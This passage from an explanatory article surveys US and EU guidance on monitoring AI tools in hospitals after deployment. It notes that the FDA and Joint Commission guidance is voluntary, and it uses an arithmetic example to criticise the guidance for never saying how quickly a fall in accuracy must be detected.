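Official guidance now includes monitoring as part of using AI, but much of it is voluntary. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued nonbinding draft guidance on how makers of AI-enabled medical devices should manage those devices throughout their life, including after sale. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, released voluntary guidance written with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. It recommends that hospitals continuously monitor the quality of their AI tools and confidentially report safety problems.

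The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform after sale. Hospitals and other deployers must monitor the systems and tell the provider about risks. Like the rules on human oversight, these duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Amoei and colleagues complain that guidance consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works. Monitoring has the same problem, since none of these documents specifies how quickly a hospital must be able to detect a given fall in accuracy. A hospital that checked 20 outcomes a quarter could fairly describe its AI as monitored, yet it would need more than ten months to collect the 69 outcomes in the example above.
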